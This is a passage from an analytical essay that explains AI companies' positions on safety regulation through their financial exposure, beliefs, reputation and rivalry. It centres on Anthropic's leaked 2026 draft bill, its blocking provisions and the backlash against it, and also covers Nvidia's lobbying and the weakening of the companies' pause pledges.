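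Open release explains Meta's position better than Google's or Microsoft's, since their best models were closed. It may explain less of Meta's position in future, because Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without the weights. If open weights were Meta's main concern, its opposition to regulation should now weaken.

AI companies' other businesses can increase their exposure. For example, an EU fine on Meta would depend partly on its advertising revenue. Microsoft had a large financial interest in OpenAI when it opposed SB 1047, so it had more reason to oppose a limit on developers than its own models alone gave it.

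DuPont also resisted limits on CFCs for years, although CFCs made up about 2% of its sales. Opposition from a diversified firm is therefore unsurprising, especially when the firm has little to lose by opposing. No one knows whether Google or Meta would give way as readily as DuPont eventually did, because no one has yet forced them to choose.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia

Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in hundreds of young companies, many of which build products on models that others have trained. It campaigned against SB 1047, and industry critics of the bill focused on its effects on start-ups and open models (Local News Matters, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024). The laws passed since exempt nearly all small companies, so the firm's direct exposure looks slight.

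A venture capital firm earns most of its profit from the few companies that become enormous. A rule that applies only above $500 million in revenue would exempt almost every company the firm owns today but cover the ones it hopes to own in ten years. Liability that stopped developers from releasing free model weights would also hurt start-ups that rely on them. These two concerns give the firm a better reason to spend heavily on opposing regulation than its current companies' compliance costs do.

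Nvidia earns about nine tenths of its revenue from chips and other equipment for data centres. A law requiring safety plans costs it nothing, a limit on training would cut demand for its chips, and export controls have already cost it billions. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments, but it could reuse some of the materials, which reduced the charge by less than a fifth, to $4.5 billion.

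Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to almost $5 million in 2025, and it fought a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued against separate AI rules in every state. Nvidia fits the exposure theory better than any of the six developers, since its lobbying rose sharply when a rule stranded assets that had few other uses. But it was also becoming one of the world's most valuable companies, and would probably have hired more lobbyists anyway.

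### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The proposals came from a policy framework Anthropic published in June.

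Anthropic's leaked draft bill required independent evaluators to examine developers and their models, and to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as payment did not depend on the result. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. The draft also overrode state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but left child safety and civil rights laws in place.

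Safety advocates compared Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which would license the most important evaluators and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to court first. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) made the most detailed case. It argued that evaluators could certify themselves, so developers could choose the most lenient one. When deciding whether to block a model, the court could not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

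Hashim also objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He acknowledged that parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on developers' security and on AI systems that escape control or automate AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the reply and disputes it. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as a bill, and that the bill did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to narrow the wording on state laws, especially so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut its models down. He wrote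 that the risk thresholds came from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also defended a role for the courts in blocking, comparing it to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers.

Mowshowitz answered that a court can issue an emergency order against a workplace danger without first notifying the employer, and that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He added that the government could already do this informally, as it had with Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a formal procedure would be better.

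In December Amodei took responsibility for the draft and admitted two mistakes, that it looked like a finished bill and that it overrode too much state law. He said he had not read it, because it was not a serious attempt to get a law passed. This is a little hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the draft's policies. Amodei still defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power over releases may become careless and approve too much, while one that must justify itself to a judge will investigate properly.

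That is a reasonable argument for judicial review, but it doesn't explain why the judge should weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm from leaving the model available. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are also temporary, so a developer could contest them without the government first having to win in court.

The draft's lenient treatment of blocking matches Anthropic's exposure. If a developer with one main model faces a 5% chance each year of a mistaken 45-day suspension that would remove 12% of the year's revenue, its expected loss is 0.6% of revenue. An outside testing organisation the size of Britain's AI Security Institute would cost 0.13%. A company that wanted to look strict at little cost would accept testing and resist suspension.

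Anthropic also had reason to distrust the executive branch. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Hashim attributes the draft partly to this experience. A developer that expects the government to single it out will care more about blocking powers than its competitors do, even if their assets are identical.

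### Beliefs, reputation and rivalry

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's support of regulation is that its founders believe AI is dangerous. Several of them left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly over disagreements about safety. This explanation fits Anthropic's position on SB 1047 quite well, because the company had reasons to oppose the bill. It was then much smaller than its main competitors, so fixed costs would have burdened it more, and Amodei says an investor threatened the company to make it oppose the bill. In 2026, again according to Amodei, Anthropic was the first large developer to propose giving the government real power to block releases, and nobody had pressed it to.

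Anthropic's reputation for caution is also an asset, because it helps attract researchers and business customers. Anthropic would lose much of that reputation if it openly fought a popular safety law. The reaction to the leaked draft supports this explanation. Advocates were angrier with Anthropic over a weak bill than they usually are with companies that want no bill at all, and within four days Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of the bill. Opposing a safety law would therefore damage Anthropic in a way that it would not damage Meta, even if complying with the law cost both companies the same.

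The private draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress, but it followed a framework Anthropic had published months earlier, so the company's private and public positions were fairly close. A company that cared only about its reputation might have asked for strict rules in public and weaker ones in private. The draft is better evidence that Anthropic's support for regulation has limits than that its public statements were false.

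Rivalry gives developers a third motive. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that well-resourced developers already do everything OpenAI proposed, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The argument is weaker for laws that exempt small companies, and OpenAI also wants rules that apply only to a handful of developers. Amodei writes that he studied the economics of regulatory capture in 2024 and found that most critics misapplied it to AI. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the thresholds that exempt small companies support it.

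A rule might still help some large developers compete against others. When Musk supported SB 1047, xAI was about a year and a half old and behind the leaders, so it could gain from anything that slowed them. He had also warned about AI for a decade and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His support fits both commercial interest and concern about AI's risks, and xAI's silence on later bills does not show which motive he had.

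Of these explanations, belief and reputation best explain why Anthropic and OpenAI differ despite their similar assets. Fear of later rules best explains why Google and Meta oppose rules that would cost them little. Both judgements are tentative, because the six firms differ in founders, customers, age and release policy all at once. Looking at more bills adds little evidence, since a developer that opposes one state bill because it wants a national law will tend to oppose the next for the same reason. Another six firms with the same assets might have taken quite different positions.

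### Support for rules that cost almost nothing

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Amodei told a reporter much the same about testing and disclosure, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A developer that would accept any reasonable safety rule and one that would fight anything costing more than 1% of its value would both support a law that costs 0.01% of their value, so we could not tell them apart by their support.

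Costlier proposals have divided the developers more sharply. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about it. OpenAI says it supports independent audits in Massachusetts, so it may object to how often or how thoroughly the evaluators would work. Even this rule would probably cost Anthropic well under 1% of its revenue unless the evaluations delayed releases.

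Developers' promises to pause are a harder test, because keeping one would mean giving up sales. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger levels (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The group included the review's top-ranked company, Anthropic, which received a C+.

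Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for rules that could slow them down. Amodei wants waiting periods when AI systems are used to build their successors, evaluators with the same access as employees, and the power to block dangerous releases. He also now says federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, so the company has not yet had to operate under them.

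A developer that drops a voluntary pause while asking for a compulsory one is acting consistently with its exposure, because it loses much less from a delay when its rivals have to wait too. A developer that is already ahead might lose least, since its rivals could not catch up while they waited. But a developer that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for a compulsory pause.
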